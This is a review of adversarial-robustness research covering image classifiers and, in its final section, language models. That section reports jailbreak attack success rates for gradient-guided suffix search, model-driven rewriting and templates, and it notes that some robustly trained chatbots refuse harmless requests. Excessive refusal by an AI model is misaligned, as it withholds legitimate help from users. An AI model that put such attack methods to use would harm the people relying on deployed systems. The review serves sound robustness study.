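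Their test with 20 million generated images supports this. Robust accuracy was 63.8% in a 400-pass run and 67.3% in a 2,400-pass run, and standard accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.5%. The shorter run ended before the network had seen every generated image once. Early stopping no longer mattered, since the best checkpoint was always within 0.3 points of the last one. Without generated images, a 400-pass run peaked at pass 86 and then lost almost ten points.

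Without generated images, the training loss was close to zero at the end of training, and the robust generalization gap was nearly 60 points. Adding more generated images lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy, so a growing share of the remaining test error was already present in training. Uesato and colleagues had also found in 2019 that, with their larger sets of photographs, robust accuracy was low even on the training images. Increasing the network's depth from 34 to 106 layers raised their robust test accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%.

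The argument that robustness is mainly a problem of generalization therefore fits CIFAR-10 with its original 50,000 images much better than CIFAR-10 with millions of generated ones. With the generated images, the network needs more capacity and more training, and remedies for overfitting help little. Wang and colleagues tried five kinds of data augmentation, including CutMix, and none beat simple flips and crops once they had a million generated images. Pang and colleagues had recommended a batch size of 128 for the original dataset, but with five million generated images, 2,048 was the best size tested and gave 1.6 points more robust accuracy than 128.

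### Scaling laws for adversarial training

If the limit is now capacity and training, one would like to know how much of each is needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with more than 200 training runs. They varied three things:

- **Network size.** Eight wide residual networks had between 6 and 316 million weights.
- **Amount of data.** Most training sets had between 5 and 100 million generated images, and the network saw each image about once.
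- **Image quality.** Seven settings of the generators had FIDs between 35.5 and 1.65.

They then fitted curves to the test loss under attack in three ways. The simplest takes the lowest loss that any run achieved at each amount of compute and fits a power law to those points. The second assumes a formula for the loss in terms of the number of weights $N$, the number of images $D$ and the FID $F$. With the fitted constants, it is

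$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third term is a lower limit that depends only on image quality. The third fit uses a similar formula, in which poor images also limit how much additional data can help.

According to these fits, the best network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its compute budget and had too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same compute and more images. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point more than the larger network, with nearly the same standard accuracy. Another network, trained only on 300 million generated images and shown each one once, reached 93.3% standard accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

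Their best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeated, which took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It reached 93.7% standard and 73.7% robust accuracy. For this network, the formula gives

$$0.059+0.075+0.561=0.695.$$

Bartoldson and colleagues use a linear function to convert loss to accuracy. For this value, it gives an accuracy of about 74% under PGD, or about 73% under AutoAttack.

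Most of the loss is the constant floor, and the model-size and data terms fall very slowly. Halving the model-size term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both takes roughly 370 times the compute and raises accuracy by five points. Even with unlimited weights and images, accuracy at this image quality would reach only about 84%. A perfect image generator would raise that limit to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class chips.

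### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the fit, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the test images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

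On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 points lower than their accuracy on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Most of these were unclear, but 39% seemed to show a specific wrong class, which the network and most of the people agreed on. In one example, a horse looked like another animal after the attack.

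The perturbation budget is meant to allow only changes that don't affect what an image shows, but at 8/255 it also allows changes that make about 7% of the test images unrecognizable as their original class. A network with 100% robust accuracy would still have to give these images their original labels, so perfect robust accuracy is the wrong target at this budget. Excluding these images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. It still misclassifies about one in five of the remaining images, so most of its errors are on images that people can still recognize.

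A permanent list of invalid images would be difficult to make because the attack depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one. As networks improve, attacks on them may have to alter visible content more often, so the share of invalid images could grow. The 90% figure also does not strictly measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network. An attack aimed at people would presumably fool them more often. A smaller budget would avoid some of these problems, but it would also exclude many changes that people hardly notice.

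### How far to trust the curves

The fitted curves have passed some tests. The second formula predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images that weren't used for the fit. It also predicted the best network's accuracy to within about a point, although that network used roughly six times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations extrapolates almost a billion times further.

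The three fits diverge long before that. At $10^{25}$ operations and with images of current quality, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The same straight line converts these to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The first fit has no floor, so it would eventually predict a loss of zero. The predicted ceiling with perfect images also depends on the formula, since the third fit puts it at about 87%. The straight line comes from networks with less than 75% robust accuracy, and nobody knows whether it holds at 90%. The close match between the predicted ceiling and human performance may be partly luck.

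The slow pace of improvement is a safer conclusion than the exact ceiling, because all three fits imply it within the range of compute tried so far. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness (2024)* notes that an earlier study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness (2023)*, also concluded that scale alone isn't a full solution for images. Later results are consistent with slow improvement. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 75.3% robust accuracy, 1.6 points more than the best network of 2024, and its standard accuracy is within 0.1 points of that network's. By the second formula, a gain of that size takes about four times the compute.

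All of this assumes one family of networks, one training method and one dataset of tiny images. A better method would shift the curves, as the better generator did in 2023. Compute can also be used for prediction instead of training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling (2025)* tested this on models that take both images and text. For a model with only light adversarial training, extra compute at prediction time added little robustness until the researchers reduced the attack budget to 16/255. At that budget, it helped even a model with no adversarial training. Their explanation is that extra compute helps only if the attacked image still resembles the training data. If so, adversarial training and compute at prediction time would each add to the other's benefit.

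## What comparisons of released models show

Research groups have released well over a hundred adversarially trained image networks, which anyone can compare without training more. Papers about them usually report standard and robust accuracy but not what the same design would score after ordinary training, so a reader who sees 84% standard accuracy can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by two points or ten. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel estimated this reduction for the 186 RobustBench models, using several kinds of ordinarily trained network as the baseline.

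### The cost depends on the baseline

Some baselines come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published benchmark results. For 184 of the models, the baseline is an ordinary network with the same architecture, which Bunzel matched by hand. The table shows the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Against the best ordinary network | Against the median ordinary network | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact matches only |
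|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

(Some of the paper's figure captions contradict these results. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% standard accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.5%.)

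The best ordinary ImageNet network is CoCa, with 91.0% accuracy. It is very large and was pretrained on an enormous set of outside images, so the 17.9-point gap reflects its size and data as well as the accuracy lost to robustness. Bunzel also computed a baseline from networks without extra data, but CoCa is the best entry there too, so that filter evidently doesn't work well. The comparison between matched architectures comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

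The gap in standard accuracy for a single robust network also depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy has 93.6% standard accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary network but only 2.4 points below an ordinary WRN-28-10 at 96.0%.

About half of the matches are approximate. All 30 on ImageNet are exact, but 94 of the 154 on the CIFAR datasets use a related architecture because nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. For example, WRN-40-8 stands in for the much larger WRN-70-16. One robust WRN-70-16 at the $\ell_2$ budget has 95.51% standard accuracy, 0.17 points above the ordinary WRN-40-8. This is weak evidence that robustness did not reduce its standard accuracy, since an ordinary WRN-70-16 might well have scored higher.

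On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches seem to contain an error. Bunzel puts a robust WRN-70-16 with 75.13% standard accuracy 20.21 points below its match, so the match must have 95.34%, which is exactly the accuracy of WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Against that figure, the 38 robust networks lose 14.1 points on average, close to the 14.0 from exact matches, so 17.5 is probably too high.

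Even exact matches control only for architecture. Many of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on millions of generated images, while the ordinary baselines were trained on the original ones. For the ImageNet baselines, Bunzel used accuracies from an older training recipe, although higher accuracies exist for some of the same architectures. Both differences make the loss of standard accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is. Even so, only two of the four groups include a robust network with higher standard accuracy than its match, and the largest margins are 0.40 and 0.39 percentage points.

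### How both accuracies can rise while every network pays

The robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 have an average standard accuracy of 62.6%, and those from 2024 have 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, standard and robust accuracy have both risen a lot since the network of Mądry and colleagues. Both can rise over the years even if making each network more robust still lowers its standard accuracy, as a small invented example shows.

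| Design | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 94% | 84% | 45% |
| Middle | 96% | 88% | 55% |
| Newest | 97% | 92% | 65% |

Among the three adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy is ten points higher for every four additional points of standard accuracy, a perfect positive correlation. Yet adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of the three designs by 10, 8 and 5 points. If we include the ordinary networks, which have a robust accuracy of zero, the correlation over all six becomes about −0.7, so its sign depends on which networks we compare.

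Better designs and more data raise both standard and robust accuracy, while adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Comparing models from different years therefore mostly measures improvements in designs and data. Measuring how much standard accuracy adversarial training removes requires comparing each network with the same network trained without it.

The comparison across years still shows that the images themselves don't limit accuracy to the levels the older networks reached. A single newer network with both higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy is enough to show this, whatever its architecture or training data.

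Bunzel also compared the standard accuracy of each year's robust networks with that of the best ordinary network published by then. On CIFAR-10, the average difference fell from 14.9 points in 2020 to 6.3 in 2023, then rose to 8.1 in 2024. The best ordinary accuracy has been 99.5% since 2020 and can hardly rise further, so any improvement in robust networks' standard accuracy now narrows the difference. The difference for 2018 is only 6.4 points, but that year's baseline of 93.57% is wrong, or at least incomplete, because the ordinary WRN-28-10 had reached 96.0% in 2016.

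### The dimension of what a network recognizes

Researchers can also use released networks to test explanations of why some networks are more robust than others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they recognize each class in far too many images. It defines a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" therefore includes any pattern of noise that the network classifies as a cat with a probability above 0.9.

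To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise, change its pixels by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the class, and stop when it passes 0.9. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the *participation ratio* is

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

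Ten directions with equal variance give a dimension of 10. If one of them has nine times the variance of each of the others, the dimension falls to 3.6.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% standard accuracy, the samples have about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Photographs of a single class have about 10 dimensions by the same measure, and about 20 by a measure based on the distances between neighbouring samples. High standard accuracy evidently does very little to restrict how a network labels images unlike photographs.

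Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every image, so an adversary never has far to go. They model the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random among images with $D$ pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random pixel values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, and the ellipsoid can't make up any of this difference in the $D-d$ directions in which it is flat. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509 for a large ellipsoid with 20 dimensions and 470 for one with 250. In simulations with all 3,072 dimensions, it fell to about 50.

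The ellipsoid shows that dimension can matter, but size matters just as much. When $R$ is close to zero, the formula gives about 512 for every $d$, because a tiny ball is far from almost everything whatever its dimension. The simulated distance is also too large to explain adversarial examples, since an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3.0, far below 50.

The measurements on real networks are stronger evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, those with a lower dimension tend to have higher robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues plot this relationship and call it a clear negative correlation, but they don't give a coefficient. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the dimension ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class, while the most robust networks average about 250. The squared distance from random noise to the set also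 grew as the dimension fell, from almost zero for the highest dimensions to about 600 for the lowest.

In the most robust networks, the sets for a few classes come closer to photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets had dimensions of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples from them are recognizable animals. Samples from sets with high dimensions look like noise.

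The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, where the set for an ordinary ResNet-50 had over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the set for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

Part of the relation between dimension and distance probably comes from the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change to a noise image is enough for a network to label it a cat with high confidence, the resulting samples are still almost the original noise, so their dimension has to be close to 3,072. The high dimension and the short distance would then both result from the network's sensitivity to small changes. The result does show that almost any noise image is close to one that an ordinary network labels a cat with high confidence, but it doesn't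 show that the high dimension causes the short distance.

The threshold of 0.9 may also favour robust networks. They typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images a probability of 60–70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a constant greater than 1 would lower these probabilities and shrink the set without affecting robust accuracy.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody can solve adversarial examples without reducing the dimension. The correlation is consistent with this, but adversarial training might also lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy separately. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. One test would be to train a network to be unsure about noise, without any adversarial examples, and then measure its accuracy on attacked photographs. If the dimension fell but robust accuracy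 stayed near zero, a low dimension would not be sufficient for robustness, though it could still be necessary.

### Training-set size and model size

Bartoldson and colleagues derived their scaling laws from training runs designed for the purpose. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for similar trends in 36 released networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified images that a network misclassifies after the images are changed. This measure leaves out images that the network already misclassified, so better standard accuracy alone doesn't improve it.

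The success rate was on average 3.2 points lower with ten times as many training images and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. But larger networks usually train on more images, and the correlation between the two was 0.59 in this sample. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times the data fell to 0.46 points and the effect of ten times the weights fell to 12.5. The fit on data alone predicts an improvement of about 13 points from the smallest training set to the largest, while the joint fit predicts only about 2. Most of the apparent benefit of data may therefore have come from the larger networks that used it.

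The kind of data could matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2 network, which learned without labels from 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP networks came close, but they trained on about 155 times as many images. The networks also differ in their training objectives and architectures, so we can't attribute the result to image selection alone.

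Despite the paper's title, these results are weak evidence about robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under the worst-case change within a budget. The tests were random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric masks laid over the image, inserted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. None of them used the network's gradients to search for the most damaging change, so a network can handle most of these images and still fail against an adversary who does. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a success rate of nearly 50% on these tests, while another that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a robust accuracy of zero.

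Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on masked images, which is closer to a test of transfer to unseen perturbations. The fine-tuned networks handled masks with new shapes and orientations but not new colours. Six human participants stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque version of the hardest mask, while the best networks reached about 87%.

### Similarity to human vision

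If people are hard to fool, networks whose vision is more like theirs might be too. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 networks on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for measuring how closely networks resemble biological vision. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its accuracy on ordinary and distorted images. Hoak and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack on ImageNet images, using three small limits on how much each image could change.

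The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average score accounts for.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

General similarity to human vision is therefore a poor guide to robustness, and a worse one as the perturbation budget grows. The largest of these budgets is only a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget.

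Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At the largest perturbation budget, the best neural predictor was how closely a network's responses to natural textures matched those of V2, an early visual area. Networks that classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflict were also more robust. Hoak and colleagues call such benchmarks strong predictors, but the scale on their correlation plot runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation. They also computed 315 correlations, so about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance if there were no relation. A correlation near 0.4 among 144 independent networks would be hard to get by chance, but many of these networks are variants of the same few designs.

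Adversarial training could also produce the pattern without any benefit from human-like vision. Some of the 144 networks had adversarial training, and the most robust ones form a tight cluster with similar benchmark scores. If adversarial training makes networks both more robust and more sensitive to shape, the two will correlate even if a preference for shape doesn't itself improve robustness. Hoak and colleagues suggest training networks to do better on these benchmarks, which would test whether a preference for shape improves robustness.

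A newer study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), found no sign of a relation among networks that are already robust. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

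The researchers tested 17 other networks from RobustBench on the same pictures. On average, the networks' choices matched a person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's choices matched 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't match people's choices more often. This is weak evidence that robust accuracy and agreement with people are unrelated, because all 17 networks came from the top of the leaderboard and so differ less in robustness than networks in general. With only 17 networks, a correlation also has to be around 0.5 to be statistically significant.

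Reznik and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that adversarial training requires stable answers only within a small distance of the training photographs, and these pictures lie further away. Robust accuracy has the same limit, so a network could in principle reach 100% and still disagree with people about unusual images.

### Mixed differences and selection

Reznik and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from differences between their 17 networks, which vary in training method, pretraining, and how their makers filtered and altered the data. They also had only one trained copy of each network, so a difference between two designs could be partly due to the random starting weights. These problems affect every comparison in this section. A statistical adjustment like the one by Zimmerli and colleagues can separate the effects of two measured quantities, but it can't correct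 for differences that nobody recorded.

Matching models helps with some of these problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of 326 released image networks, restricts each comparison to designs that exist in every version being compared. To judge the effect of adversarial training, for example, it leaves out designs that nobody has trained adversarially. Bunzel similarly matches architectures. It would be better to compare each robust network with an ordinary version trained on the same images and tuned equally carefully, and Bunzel proposes to train the ordinary versions that are missing.

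Leaderboards add a selection effect. RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy, so researchers have a reason to submit the most robust version of their method, even when it is less accurate on ordinary images, as with TRADES on the wide networks of Wu and colleagues. Bunzel's averages therefore describe networks mostly tuned for robustness, and the same methods could reduce standard accuracy less at milder settings. Exceptions include MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and has the highest standard accuracy of the 98 networks, at 95.2%.

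Ranking by one attack also rewards networks that happen to resist that attack. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations partly to keep new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack. The network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 adds an operation called MeanSparse to a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that works around the added operation lowers this to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks the modified network second, behind the original. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench likewise lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack, below the 42.66% for the unmodified network by Wang and colleagues.

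## Whether the findings carry over to language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An adversary can change a pixel value in an image by 3%, but in text can only insert, delete or replace whole tokens. PGD doesn't apply directly because it takes small gradient steps, and no valid input lies between two tokens. The adversary has to search among whole strings, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token strings.

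Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the adversary's problem in a form that covers both images and text:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal{C}(x)}d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big).$$

The adversary searches the allowed versions $\mathcal{C}(x)$ of an input $x$ for the one that changes the model's output most, as measured by $d_{\text{out}}$. For an image classifier, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ contains the images within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. There is no agreed definition of either for a chatbot. Most attacks on chatbots don't limit how far the new text may be from the original, and whether an answer counts as harmful depends on the judge, which is often another language model.

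Attacks on images break nearly every undefended network, but in 2025 automated attacks often failed even against undefended language models, and attacks that people wrote by hand worked better. Schwinn and colleagues therefore suspect that tests with automated attacks overestimate robustness.

Standard accuracy, too, has to be defined more broadly for language models, so that it includes whether they answer harmless requests. A chatbot that refuses every request would resist all attempts to get harmful answers from it, but it would be useless. Making a model more robust can lower its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, or make it refuse harmless requests.

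### Model size and adversarial training in text classifiers

Howe and colleagues avoided most of these problems by turning language models into classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, they replaced each model's last layer with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples. The six tasks included recognizing spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer. Most of the experiments used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights.

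Their attacks only added a short string of tokens to the text, usually at the end. In two tasks, the added string by construction can't change the right answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a sample by hand. This largely avoids the problem of the CIFAR-10 images that no longer show their class.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust only on some tasks. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. A second family of models, Qwen2.5, showed similarly mixed results.

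Howe and colleagues did adversarial training in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unmodified text. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. Accuracy on unmodified validation examples usually stayed the same or rose.

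On spam, even the smallest model started with 98% standard accuracy, so a success rate below 5% implies a robust accuracy of at least about 93% on new examples under this attack. The robust generalization gap is therefore at most about 7 points, compared with 50 on CIFAR-10. The type of attack may explain both the small gap and the lack of an accuracy-robustness trade-off. An image perturbation changes the same pixels that contain the useful patterns, so a robust network may have to stop using some of those patterns. The spam attack only adds a few odd tokens after the original text, so a classifier can become robust by learning to ignore them, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

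Tests with other attacks fit this explanation. Robustness to the gradient-guided attack carried over well to a weaker attack that also added tokens at the end. When the adversary inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while some of the smaller ones stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably robust, although Howe and colleagues ran this last test with only one random seed. Like image models, the classifiers generalized poorly to some unseen perturbations, even though they generalized well to new examples.

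Howe and colleagues also found that when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attack success rate rose at every model size they compared. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it, but none of the models they tested had reached that point.

### Two studies that disagree about size

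Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that capacity itself makes a model more robust. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its input, as in Kumano's work. Their adversary doesn't edit any text. It shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance $\rho$, and the loss of a simplified transformer under the worst such shift is at most

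$$L_0+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

In the bound, $L_0$ is the loss without a shift, $d$ is the number of input features, $N$ is the number of examples in the input, and $m$ is the dimension of each attention head, which represents capacity. As long as the first added term dominates, a model with four times the capacity can tolerate twice the shift. In simulations with $m$ between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root. But the term with $\rho^2$ doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, so beyond some size the bound guarantees further improvement only with more examples.

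Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 pretrained language models from five families, with 100 million to 7 billion weights. They say the results qualitatively support the theory, provided that a model can learn from examples in its input. This condition is needed because capacity can't make a model more robust on a task it can't do.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found no such benefit in *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers so that the scores can be used to train it. An attack succeeds if an edited bad answer outscores a good one, so nobody has to judge whether a text is harmful. Of three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, the 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised the answer's score more often as model size increased.

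These results are compatible because Zhang, Zhang and Liu measure how loss changes when the mix of tasks shifts, while Tamber and colleagues search for the worst edits to a single answer. A larger model could handle unusual tasks better and still have just as many weak spots for a search to find.

Differences in training could also matter. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Unlike the classifiers, these chatbots had received safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from it. The three reward models had no known adversarial training, so larger size was less likely to help them in this way. A ranking of only three models is also weak evidence of a general pattern.

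### How attack effort changes the comparison

Tamber and colleagues gave their attacks up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidate texts per round, or about 131,000 candidates. When they limited the attacks to about 8,000 candidates, adversarial training appeared to lower the success rate of attacks on a search model much more than it did under the full attack. Two studies that allow different numbers of candidates could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

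*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how many arithmetic operations an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 chatbots under three kinds of attack. Each cell gives that number in trillions, then the success rate after ten steps.

| Weights | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
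| 0.5 billion | 20 / 99% | 16 / 99% | 8 / 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 / 81% | 34 / 97% | 13 / 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 / 73% | 39 / 97% | 23 / 94% |

The gradient-guided attack needs 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but the templates need only 2.8 times as much. How much a model's size appears to protect it therefore depends on which attack a study uses.

Part of the contrast comes from how compute is counted. Each step of the gradient-guided search runs the target model more than a hundred times, so a model with about 15 times as many weights makes each step take up to 15 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold increase may therefore come from running a larger model. A template attack runs the target only once per attempt, and a judge model of fixed size uses much of the compute. The success rates after ten steps don't depend on how compute is counted,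 and they still show that size helps more against the gradient-guided attack.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also followed one 8-billion-weight model, Tulu 3, through its stages of training. The table shows attack success rates after ten steps.

| Stage | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
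| Then training on preferences between answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most robust after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages undid much of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the preference data included few attacks and because rewards for correct answers can make refusals a lower priority. If so, this conflict between robustness and usefulness comes from what the training rewards, and adding attacked examples to the later stages might reduce it.

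Safety training can lower robustness to attacks it doesn't cover. Attacks that rewrite requests succeeded 75% of the time against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, down from 98% without the extra training. But the gradient-guided search succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%. The extra training used adversarial requests in natural language, while the search produces strings that hardly resemble language.

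### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training for chatbots takes far less compute if it perturbs the model's *embeddings* instead of searching for attack strings. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model's first layer produces for each token. Because these numbers can change by small amounts, a developer can run PGD on them within a fixed budget, as with pixel values, although the perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real token.

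*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds a reweighting step to three existing methods that perturb embeddings. The step weights each attacked example in proportion to $e^{L/\tau}$ rather than equally, where $L$ is the example's loss and $\tau$ sets the strength of the reweighting. At $\tau=1$, an example with a loss of 3 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1. At $\tau=10$, it counts only 1.2 times as much. Moderate reweighting worked best, probably because a few very hard examples dominate training when the reweighting is too strong.

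They tested the models on direct harmful requests, harmful requests disguised by three kinds of attack, a knowledge test, and 40 harmless requests. In the table, "learned" and "recomputed" are two ways of setting $\tau$ during training.

| Model and training | Average attack success | Knowledge test | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 5.0% | 64.9% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks, released version | 1.25% | 63.5% | 85% |
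| Embedding attacks, retrained version | 6.25% | 64.2% | 100% |
| The same, with learned reweighting | 0% | 63.6% | 65% |
| The same, with recomputed reweighting | 4.5% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Embedding and text attacks, with learned reweighting | 1.25% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Embedding and text attacks, with learned reweighting | 0% | 57.4% | 100% |

Checking only the knowledge test would miss most of the decline in ordinary performance. Knowledge scores fall by less than two points in every row of the table, but scores on harmless requests range from 65% to 100%. The version of Llama 3 that resisted every attack failed on 14 of the 40 harmless requests, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. One reweighted version of Zephyr, not shown in the table, handled only 47.5% of the harmless requests.

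This tradeoff can be avoided. With attacks on both embeddings and text, reweighted training made Zephyr far more robust and left its score on harmless requests at 100%. The exact rates are uncertain, though, because each harmless request counts for 2.5 points, and even an attack that fails in all 40 attempts could have a true success rate of about 7%.

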